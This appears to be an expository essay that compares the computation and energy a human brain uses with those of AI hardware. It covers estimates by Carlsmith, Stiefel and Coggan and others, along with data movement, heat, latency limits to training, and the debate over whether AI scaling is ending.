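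Sandberg also compared the figure with speech transcription, which a GPU of the time could do fairly well at about 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If Krauss had meant GPUs, which are more efficient than the average computer, his 10 terawatts would imply 10²² FLOP/s for the brain, and transcribing speech would take a hundred-billionth of that. Understanding speech is a small part of what a brain does, but surely a larger part than this.

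The timetable is doubtful too. Sandberg says energy per operation had been halving every 1.57 years, which would shorten the 120 years to 63. But Krauss asked when a computer would match the brain's 10 watts. A machine could think as well as a person long before that if somebody was willing to pay for the electricity.

At the H100's efficiency, 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 280 megawatts, one 35,000th of what Krauss calculated. By Sandberg's figures, using a GPU instead of an average computer accounts for a factor of 25 in this difference. The rest comes from newer chips and from the short 16-bit numbers that AI can work with. 280 megawatts is still a lot for a single mind, but a large data centre uses about that much.

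### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan set out the argument in much more detail. They call their formula the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

| Term | Meaning | Their value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E(brain) | power of one human brain | 12 watts |
| f | how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
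| G | number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match | 8 × 10⁹ |
| s | factor by which the machine has to surpass them | 3 |

The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about a fiftieth of the Sun's output. Stiefel and Coggan also give a more optimistic estimate, in which the machine only has to surpass one person (G = 1). That machine would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times US generating capacity in 2022.

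They get f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a whole mouse brain in realistic biological detail:

1. The project simulated 10 million neurons of a cortical circuit on processors that drew 270 kilowatts and had a speed of 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One second of brain activity took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times as long as in a living animal.
2. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, and a human brain a thousand times as many again. If power grows in proportion, a human brain needs 2.7 billion watts, still in slow motion.
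3. Stiefel and Coggan compare this with the brain's 12 watts and put the ratio at 9 × 10⁸.
4. To run at the speed of life, the machine would need 30,000 times the power, so they multiply the ratio by 30,000 and arrive at 2.7 × 10¹³.

Step 3 contains an arithmetic error, since 2.7 billion divided by 12 is 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting it makes f about 6.8 × 10¹² and lowers both results by a factor of four, which does not change the conclusion.

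Stiefel and Coggan regard their f as a lower bound because the simulation left out much of what happens in brain tissue, including much of the processing within a neuron's branches, synaptic changes during learning, and the glia, the cells that support neurons. Some of the brain's 12 watts also goes into upkeep, so its computing must use less than that. They don't expect other technologies to help soon. Optical links save energy in moving data but not in computing, quantum computers are still too limited, and reversible computing is unlikely to be fast enough.

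Coggan repeated the argument with six other researchers in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026). They write that mimicking a human brain, going by present knowledge of its computations, would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They also consider "Agent 4", the superintelligent system in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, "very likely physically impossible with current chip architectures". They do no separate calculation for Agent 4, so this claim rests on the Erasi equation. Despite the word "physically", the claim is about a technology limit. Most of the article suggests ways past that limit, such as chips that, like the brain, keep most of their neurons silent at any moment.

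The population term G is the easiest part of the equation to drop. Stiefel and Coggan include it because people achieve much more in groups, though they admit that ten people do not produce ten times the output of one. Eight billion brains also spend most of their effort on the same things, such as seeing, walking and talking. A machine could outdo every physicist alive without also doing everyone's everyday thinking.

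The factor s weakens their case, if anything. They chose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. If tripling brain size again made as much difference as there is between chimpanzees and people, a machine as efficient as a brain could be superintelligent on 36 watts. Their case therefore depends almost entirely on f, and f depends on the assumption that a machine has to do what the Blue Brain simulation did.

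### How many operations a brain's work takes

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes a different approach. Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. This is not an estimate of the minimum, since a cleverer design might need far fewer.

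The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the signals between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks each neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Deciding when each of the 10¹¹ neurons should spike takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range. He expects learning to fit within it too. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through slowly spreading chemicals, but most of them are slower, less precise or rarer, and he doubts they add much to the total.

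Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it does 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. It does more than that, and neural networks that predict its signals may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain, and scaling up the neural network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did the same with the visual cortex and a program that recognises objects in photographs, and got 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he calls some of the inputs "very made-up".

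He also tried to use the Landauer limit to set a ceiling. On 20 watts, an ideal computer could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit, and about 10²¹ if each erased eight. This is not a strict bound on what a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP. Still, several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

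The last method estimates the brain's computing power from its communication. AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second and multiplied that number by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight top supercomputers. The result was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, an estimate Carlsmith did not check.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He is a philosopher by training, not a neuroscientist, and in the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Still, he at least tries to measure the work the brain does. The table shows how much power a machine would need under several estimates, at the H100's efficiency.

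| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, signals between cells, low end | 10¹³ | 7 watts |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 710 watts |
| Carlsmith, signals between cells, high end | 10¹⁷ | 71 kilowatts |
| Krauss, as Sandberg reconstructs him | 4 × 10²⁰ | 280 megawatts |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 710 megawatts |
| Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human at full speed | 4.4 × 10²³ | 310 gigawatts |

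The chip is the same in every row, yet the power runs from less than a brain uses to a quarter of American generating capacity. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 at its full rate would have just about enough arithmetic. (It might not have enough memory, which is a separate problem.)

### Simulating a brain and doing its work

The last row is far above the others because it counts the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, but they still use this count to measure the computation it has to do. If the scaled-up Blue Brain simulation ran at its processors' full speed and each FLOP erased one bit, it would erase about 65 times as many bits as the Landauer limit allows a brain on 20 watts. As with the detailed neuron equations in Sandberg's estimate, nearly all of its arithmetic reproduces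 what ions and molecules do by themselves.

The same reasoning gives an absurd answer for an H100, a chip that engineers understand completely. Suppose someone who has never seen its design estimates how much computing it does from what it would take to simulate its transistors. At a modest 100 FLOP per transistor per cycle, the simulation would need 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, and would draw 10 billion watts on hardware as efficient as the H100. The chip actually does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts, so the estimate is about 15 million times too high.

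Stiefel and Coggan are right that nobody knows which details of the brain matter, whereas in a chip the voltages only have to be recognisable as 0 or 1. A real neuron does more than the simple units in artificial networks, and its branches seem to do some computing too. Carlsmith mentions a neural network built to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed neuron model, which could imply as much as 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But what goes on inside a cell can matter to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the chemistry. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s takes 710 megawatts, which is the output of a large power station rather than 800 times America's consumption.

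Stiefel and Coggan allow that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, though they say this would not solve the problem. On their own figures, it would help a great deal. Their machine that surpasses one person by a factor of three needs 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, once an error in their division is corrected. The Blue Brain processors performed about 5 billion FLOP per joule, and an H100 performs 260 times as many, which lowers the power to 930 billion watts. The factor of 1,000 lowers it further, to 930 million. A biological simulation would probably need longer numbers than the H100's 16 bits, so the real saving would be smaller. But the first phase of a single Meta data centre, expected in early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 billion watts, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from Epoch AI.

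Sandberg also questions whether a machine needs to work at the level of neurons. Special-purpose hardware could save one or two orders of magnitude. A machine can also directly do some calculations that a brain can at best approximate, because each synapse has only local information. He expects AI designed from scratch to use compact, fast processes quite unlike ours. This prediction may be right, but nobody had written such software in 2015.

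### What current AI systems use

No machine yet does everything a brain does, but people now give AI systems tasks that would take a person minutes or hours, so we can compare the energy each uses on those tasks. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use per task and adjusted them all to include the chips, the servers around them, and the building's cooling and power supply. By these estimates, a short chatbot answer uses 0.34 watt-hours, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. A 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours every hour, and a whole body uses about 100, since it runs on roughly 2,100 kilocalories of food a day.

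| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | A brain uses this in | A whole body uses this in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer from a "reasoning" model, which first works through the problem at length | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, calling itself and other programs. For a task that would have taken a programmer a full working day, the agent used about as much energy as the programmer's brain would have used in that time, and much less than the programmer's whole body. For a ten-minute task, the agent used far more than either.

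The top row is the most reliable. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query but didn't say how the company calculated it. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates a median of 0.31 and finds that some high-profile figures were 4 to 20 times too high because they were based on assumptions of inefficient equipment or use. The other two rows are less reliable. Only 22 of Bahi's 134 estimates are direct measurements, and nine of the ten estimates behind the figure for reasoning models come from one study. The range for that figure is 1.1 to 34 watt-hours.

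The energy use of AI agents is especially hard to estimate, because one request can set off many steps. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* relays a figure of 50 to 500 watt-hours for a job with 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the energy per token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes) and multiplied it by the tokens in his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) reports that Couch's daily use took as much energy as about 4,400 ordinary queries, roughly what a refrigerator uses in a day. At 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours per query, that is 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatt-hours, or about half of what Couch's body would use in the same day.

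Energy per token can also be a misleading guide to the energy a task takes. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) examined agents whose models store each number in 4 bits. This generally reduced the energy per token, but some agents needed so many more tokens that a finished task took up to 3.5 times as much energy.

These figures can also be used to check energy estimates that simply divide the number of operations by a chip's efficiency. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot's reply at about 10¹⁴ operations, which would take 71 joules, or 0.02 watt-hours, at the H100's efficiency. Bahi's figure is 17 times as high. The simple division leaves out that chips seldom work at their full arithmetic rate and that less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. The factor of 17 is very rough because the two numbers come from different estimates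 of different models.

This adjustment raises the power needed for Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from 710 watts to 12 kilowatts, about 600 times what a brain uses. The electricity would cost about two dollars an hour at the 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Americans have paid on average since 2000, adjusted for inflation. That is much less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the main expense would be the chips.

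One 12-kilowatt machine for each of eight billion people would need about 10¹⁴ watts, 80 times American generating capacity in 2022. If Carlsmith's central estimate is anywhere near right, energy could limit the number of human-level machines for a long time, but it would not prevent people from building the first million.

### Training and upbringing

The comparison changes greatly when it includes learning. Training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 50 million kilowatt-hours, according to Stanford's Emerging Technology Review as quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load*. A person who uses 100 watts from birth to the age of 20 uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours in total, including 3,500 in the brain. Training GPT-4 therefore took as much energy as about 2,900 people use in their first 20 years, or as much as about 14,000 people's brains use in that time.

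But food is only a small part of the energy used to raise a child in a rich country. Ostrovsky compares the energy used in the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the energy needs of a town of 4,000 Americans for a year, which equals the needs of 200 Americans for 20 years. Counting some of the energy used for heating, transport and lighting therefore closes much of the gap between raising a child and training a model, even though Grok 4 was much larger than GPT-4.

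Training a current model also seems to take far more computation than a person needs to learn. Recent frontier training runs take about 10²⁶ FLOP. A brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have done 6 × 10²³ FLOP by its twentieth birthday, about 1/160 as much. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, the brain's total would almost equal the training run's. It is unclear from these figures whether machines learn less efficiently than people or brains do more computing than Carlsmith thinks.

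The trained model has the large advantage that it can be copied, so one training run can serve everybody who uses it, while each person has to grow up separately. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Dividing 50 million kilowatt-hours among that many people gives 50 watt-hours each, as much as a brain uses in two and a half hours.

Both sides of these comparisons are incomplete. The machine figures for single tasks leave out chip manufacturing, failed attempts and the time people spend checking the output, and most also leave out idle servers. A figure for a final training run leaves out earlier experiments and abandoned models, which according to Ostrovsky use many times as much computing as the run itself. The human figure of 100 watts leaves out the energy needed to grow and transport food, run schools, and support the parents and teachers who raise a child. It also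 leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain a baby is born with, whereas a model's parameters usually start out as random numbers.

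## Moving data, removing heat and waiting for signals

An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP only while its arithmetic circuits have numbers to work on. The chip has to fetch most of those numbers from elsewhere, which takes far more energy and time than multiplying them.

### From memory to arithmetic and back

Suppose an H100 has to multiply by a 16-bit parameter that sits in its main memory. The number makes the following journey:

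1. The main memory consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. DRAM holds each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. To read one number, the memory has to open a row of several thousand bits, amplify their faint charges and write them all back, because reading drains them. Memory of this type uses about 4 picojoules per bit, so the number costs 64 picojoules and arrives after a few hundred nanoseconds.
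2. On the processor, the number enters a large cache, a faster memory that serves all the arithmetic circuits. From there it may have to travel 20 millimetres. Wires on a chip use about 0.05 picojoules per bit per millimetre, which adds 16 picojoules.
3. It then passes through a small cache close to one group of arithmetic circuits, about 20 nanoseconds away from them, and into a register, which holds numbers in immediate use.
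4. The circuit performs the operation, for 0.7 picojoules.
5. If the result has to go back to main memory, the return trip costs about as much as the trip out.

The round trip uses roughly 160 picojoules, more than 200 times as much as the arithmetic. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published the best-known comparison of this kind in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), for an older generation of chips:

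| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | about 4 |
| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte cache | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a 32-kilobyte cache | 20 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Sixty-four bits are just enough for the two inputs of the multiplication. If an H100 fetched both 16-bit inputs from main memory for every multiplication and still ran at full speed, the memory alone would draw about 63 kilowatts, compared with the 700 watts that the whole chip draws.

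Chips avoid this by using each number many times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show how much reuse an H100 needs. With 8-bit numbers, it can do 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second, but its main memory supplies only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it must perform about 299 operations per byte to run at full speed. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns takes n³ operations and moves 3n² bytes (two tables in, one out), which is n/3 operations per byte, so n must be at least about 900. Training uses tables of that size or larger because the program processes many examples together.

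Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* divides running a model into two stages. In the first, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, so the chip can reuse the parameters it fetches many times. In the second, the model writes its output one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read. The chip can therefore produce at most 48 tokens a second for one user, which uses only a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. If it served about 300 users at once, they could all share each read of the parameters. But each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the chip has to read separately.

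Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to specifications listed by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the 16-bit arithmetic rate of an eight-chip computer rose by a factor of 8 between Nvidia's V100 (2017) and H100 (2022), while its main memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 3.7. Dettmers writes that designers could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but that the extra arithmetic would be useless because the memory could not keep up. He says that memory already takes up almost all the area of a modern chip.

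### Why larger memories are slower

The caches on a chip all use the same kind of circuit, so the larger ones are slower mainly because signals travel farther. A flat memory with four times as many bits has four times the area and is twice as wide, so the distance to the far corner grows with the square root of the number of bits. The delay in a bare wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. Engineers insert amplifiers along the wire to make the delay proportional to length, and the energy is proportional to length with or without them. Dettmers writes that the cost of movement grows with the square of distance, but this is true only of the delay in a bare wire.

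In three dimensions, distances grow only with the cube root of the number of units. A million units arranged in a square are 1,000 units across, but in a cube they are 100 across. In *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence* (2022), Kwabena Boahen, a Stanford engineer who designs chips modelled on the brain, argues that as more multipliers are put on a flat chip, signals have to travel relatively farther, so each further increase brings less benefit. Stacking the circuits in three dimensions would shorten these distances but leave much less surface through which heat can escape.

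A rough calculation shows how severe this trade-off is. Suppose each of N units sends one signal across the whole machine, using energy proportional to the distance. In the flat machine, the total energy grows as N × N^(1/2) and the area grows as N, so the heat flow per unit of area grows as N^(1/2). In the cube, the total energy grows as N × N^(1/3), but the surface area grows only as N^(2/3), so the heat flow per unit of area grows as N^(2/3). With a million units, the cube uses a tenth as much energy as the flat machine but must remove ten times as much heat through each square centimetre of its surface.

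Boahen proposes sending fewer signals. A unit would respond when its inputs arrive in a particular order along a short stretch of dendrite, the branch on which a neuron receives signals. The order carries information that would otherwise need many more signals with precise strengths. He suggests that such AI could run on watts in a phone instead of megawatts in a data centre. He supported the proposal with a computer model of a dendrite and a conceptual design for an electronic device, but not with a working AI system.

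### Removing heat from stacked circuits

An H100 chip gives off about 700 watts of heat from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 7 for a kitchen hotplate. A stack of ten such chips, cooled only from the top, would have to shed 860 watts through each square centimetre. A stack of 73 would have to shed about 6,300, roughly what the surface of the Sun emits.

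The brain avoids the problem because its parts work slowly and seldom signal, so they produce little heat even when packed densely in three dimensions. It uses 20 watts spread over about 1.3 litres, or 15 thousandths of a watt per cubic centimetre, and blood vessels carry the heat away from every part of it. The silicon in an H100 produces roughly 70,000 times as much heat per unit of volume.

The amount of heat that a given area can dissipate depends on how it is cooled, so heat removal is a technology limit, though one that is hard to overcome. In online comments of about 2020, tim_dettmers instead listed it among the "hard physical boundaries" that would soon stop progress. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease removed 790 watts per square centimetre, nine times the H100's figure, by pumping water through narrow channels in a piece of silicon. Channels between the layers of a stack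 would make the surface available for cooling grow with the volume, as blood vessels do, but they would also take up space that the connections between layers need and make the stack harder to manufacture.

tim_dettmers also thought stacked memory was almost too unreliable to manufacture economically, and doubted that this would improve. Manufacturers now routinely stack eight or more layers of DRAM for AI chips. Memory gives off much less heat than arithmetic circuits, so these stacks do not show that anyone could pile up processors in the same way.

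### A signal across a brain and across a data centre

Designers can keep chips cool by spreading them over a building, but signals then have farther to travel. A long nerve fibre in the brain might carry a signal at 10 metres a second, so 15 centimetres takes 15 milliseconds. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second and crosses a data centre 300 metres long in 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). Network equipment adds delay, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give about 1 microsecond for one message over a fast network and about 10 microseconds for eight chips in one computer to add up their results. Even if crossing the data centre takes 10 microseconds in total, the brain's signal takes 1,500 times as long.

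Relative to how fast their parts work, a signal takes much longer to cross a data centre than a brain. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron could fire about 15 times while a signal crosses the brain. An H100 completes more than 2,700 clock cycles in the 1.5 microseconds a signal takes to cross the data centre. A program that needs distant chips to exchange results every few cycles would leave them idle nearly all the time.

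Distance therefore limits how far a machine can exceed the brain's speed, but does little to stop it from matching it. If signals can take 15 milliseconds to cross it, a machine could span 3,000 kilometres. A model with 100 blocks, each with two multiplications that take at least 9 microseconds apiece including communication, needs at least 1.8 milliseconds per token. It can therefore produce at most about 550 tokens a second, which is far faster than anyone can speak.

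### Why training steps have to wait for one another

Training is more sensitive to delay because it is a very long series of calculations that must be done in order. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and the calculation of the gradient then goes back through the layers in reverse. The next training step can begin only after the program has adjusted the parameters. Extra chips can divide the work inside a layer or process more examples at once, but they cannot finish layer 50 before layer 49.

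Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this to calculate the largest model that anyone could train in three months with present methods:

1. Their typical model has 100 blocks with two multiplications each. Going forwards and backwards makes 400 multiplications in sequence.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 on Nvidia's A100 chip, however small the multiplication, and allowed the same again for the network.
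3. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
4. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can learn from 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. By a common rule, the best use of computing is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 430 trillion parameters. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

Adding more chips cannot raise this limit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall. But when they wrote, the largest training runs used around 10²⁶ FLOP, and a single multiplication in a large run took about a millisecond, so a delay of 9 microseconds hardly mattered.

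Bandwidth becomes a problem earlier. Dividing a matrix multiplication among more chips gives each chip a smaller block. Halving the sides of a cube-shaped block cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each chip communicates twice as much per operation. To add up their partial results, each chip also has to receive about two numbers for every number in the sum. In simulations with H100s, utilization dropped below 80% of what a single chip can sustain when training runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, adding chips still speeds up training, but less and less efficiently.

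Getting the training text to the chips is not a problem, because it takes less than one megabyte a second, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of AI infrastructure. Images and video need far more. *MLSYSIM* treats the layout of the network as a separate limit, because a cluster can have fast links between neighbouring chips and still have too little capacity between its two halves.

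Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then tested what better equipment would do:

| Equipment | Training run at which utilization begins to suffer (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| H100s with their ordinary network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Every chip linked at the speed available inside one computer | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the delay | 9 × 10³¹ |

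They doubt that anything like present technology could cut delays by more than a factor of ten. So hardware alone offers about three more orders of magnitude, and only if both delay and bandwidth improve.

Changes in the training method could matter more. A gradient from a few examples is noisy. Averaging over a larger batch makes it more accurate, but this helps only up to a point. In one approximation, a step with batch size b achieves 1/(1 + B/b) of the greatest possible improvement, where B measures the noise. Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress while b is much smaller than B, but at b = B it raises progress only from a half to two thirds of the maximum. As a model gets better, B grows, so bigger batches become useful.

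Nobody is sure how quickly the useful batch size grows with the computation used in training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the sixth root, so a run a thousand times larger could use batches about three times larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek found something closer to a cube root, which would allow batches about ten times larger for the same increase in computation. Under DeepSeek's rule, utilization would stay high for runs of up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a hundred thousand times the main estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Still, a limit that depends so heavily on batch size is clearly a limit on one way of training rather than a physical limit on intelligence.

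Even a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, so cost may well stop the growth of training runs before delay does.

Since these figures were published, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has moved real systems towards the third row of the table by linking 72 chips at twice the speed at which the H100 links eight. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to the results. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that slow attempts lead to larger batches and fewer training steps in a few months. Larger batches suit large clusters, because many copies of the model can work on separate attempts without communicating. But within each attempt, the model generates tokens one after another. An attempt that takes a million tokens at 50 tokens a second lasts over five hours, so a three-month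 run has room for only about 390 consecutive rounds.

The simulations also assume that chips never fail. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) discusses the GB200's unreliability and the downtime of the backplane that connects its chips. Time lost to repairs can offset some of the advantage of tighter links.

### The case that scaling is almost over

In comments from about 2020, tim_dettmers based a forecast on these constraints. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, smaller printed structures have more defects, heat and the speed of light set limits, and larger memories are slower. He expected computers to reach all these limits within a couple of years and to fall far short of human processing power. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, and expected another one or two from networks that scale better, such as mixtures of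 experts, which use only part of the model for each token. He thought bigger clusters would help little, because doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. If quantum computers did not overcome these limits by about 2037, he thought AGI would never arrive.

He also set a high standard for AGI, requiring that it make no "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He said his forecast would be close to a more conventional one if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average.

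Training runs have grown more than 300-fold, from about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to 10²⁶ or more. That exceeds his first two orders of magnitude but is within the three or four he allowed in total. Most of the growth came from larger clusters, so he underestimated how well networking would scale.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Dettmers relies more on diminishing returns than on physical constants. (He later wrote that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text, mostly from remarks he had dictated.) His central claim is that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources, because materials take up space and interfere with one another, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. For years, exponential improvement in GPUs offset this growth. He believes their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since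 then, manufacturers have added one-time improvements: 16-bit arithmetic, special circuits for multiplying matrices, stacked memory, faster ways of copying data within the chip, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

He thinks software has little room left to improve as well. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, has one part that processes information locally and another that brings in information from farther away. He calls this design close to physically optimal. He argues that a superintelligence could not improve much on such designs, so it would fill gaps in what AI can do rather than set off runaway progress. He concludes that there is "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", or until some time between December 2026 and December 2027.

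Dettmers also warns that if new ideas improve models faster than extra hardware does, the expensive data centres will lose much of their value. Small companies might then match the leaders, and users could switch to other chips. At present the largest companies have an advantage in running models, because doing so efficiently requires many chips and enough users to keep them busy. For example, DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating output with its V3 model has 320 GPUs. Dettmers thinks better software could remove the large companies' advantage.

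His account of data movement is sound, but his forecast does not follow from it. He says that further scaling will become "physically infeasible" without calculating how large a training run physics permits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did calculate this for present methods. They expected training runs, growing 4.2-fold a year, to reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027. His forecast ends at the same time, but in their analysis utilization only begins to decline at 10²⁸ FLOP, and the latency wall is another three orders of magnitude away. His rule about exponential resources is about cost, so the limit it implies is one of supply. He also offers no calculation to show that the transformer is near an optimum.

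### Unused capacity in present chips

Dan Fu agrees that hardware has limits, but thinks that AI is still far from them. Together AI's summary gives three main reasons:

- Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% utilization. When models are running, the figure is often below 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers would add further gains.
- Current models reflect old hardware. Developers trained them on earlier chips, and the effect of clusters with over 100,000 of the newest ones has yet to appear.
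- Models are already useful for difficult work. With a person guiding them, they can write GPU kernels, the small programs that control exactly how a chip does its arithmetic.

Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double each chip's useful work. On Nvidia's GB200, 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit and four times as fast as 16-bit. Developers have trained models mostly in 4-bit, switching to 16-bit for a final phase, and matched the error of training entirely in 16-bit. This method is still a risk for the most expensive runs. Doubling utilization and moving to 4-bit would together give a factor of 4 to 8, so the claim that software and hardware design could deliver another order of magnitude is plausible.

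But low utilization supports Fu's argument only if engineers can raise it. An arithmetic circuit may be idle because the program is badly written, or because memory cannot deliver the numbers any faster. In the second case, low utilization is an example of the problem Dettmers describes. When a model generates text for a single user, an H100's memory limits utilization to a third of one percent, and better kernels cannot change that. Mixtures of experts also lower utilization, because each expert handles only some of the tokens and so reuses its parameters less. Fu's argument is stronger for training, where batches are large.

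Both of Fu's gains are also limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and 4-bit numbers can only be shortened to 3, 2 or 1 bits. His position here is similar to his opponent's, and they disagree mainly about how much improvement is left.

Dettmers and Fu appeared together on the MAD Podcast in January 2026. They agreed that the benefits of AI depend more on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it than on whether anyone builds AGI. Both were enthusiastic about agents. Fu said agents had crossed a threshold even for GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming. Dettmers, who had just published a guide to automating one's own work, thinks agents should write over 90% of all code and text. Both stressed that the results depend on the user's skill. Fu compared using agents to managing interns, who need clear context, small tasks and supervision.

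### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

GPUs have kept improving since 2018, though largely in the way Dettmers describes. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the company had made its GPUs 5,000 times faster in twelve years, which is a doubling every year. According to the summary of his lecture in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), most of this came from shorter numbers, more complex instructions, skipping zeros, and putting several pieces of silicon in one package, and little came from better manufacturing. Nvidia went from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in that time and cannot repeat that reduction.

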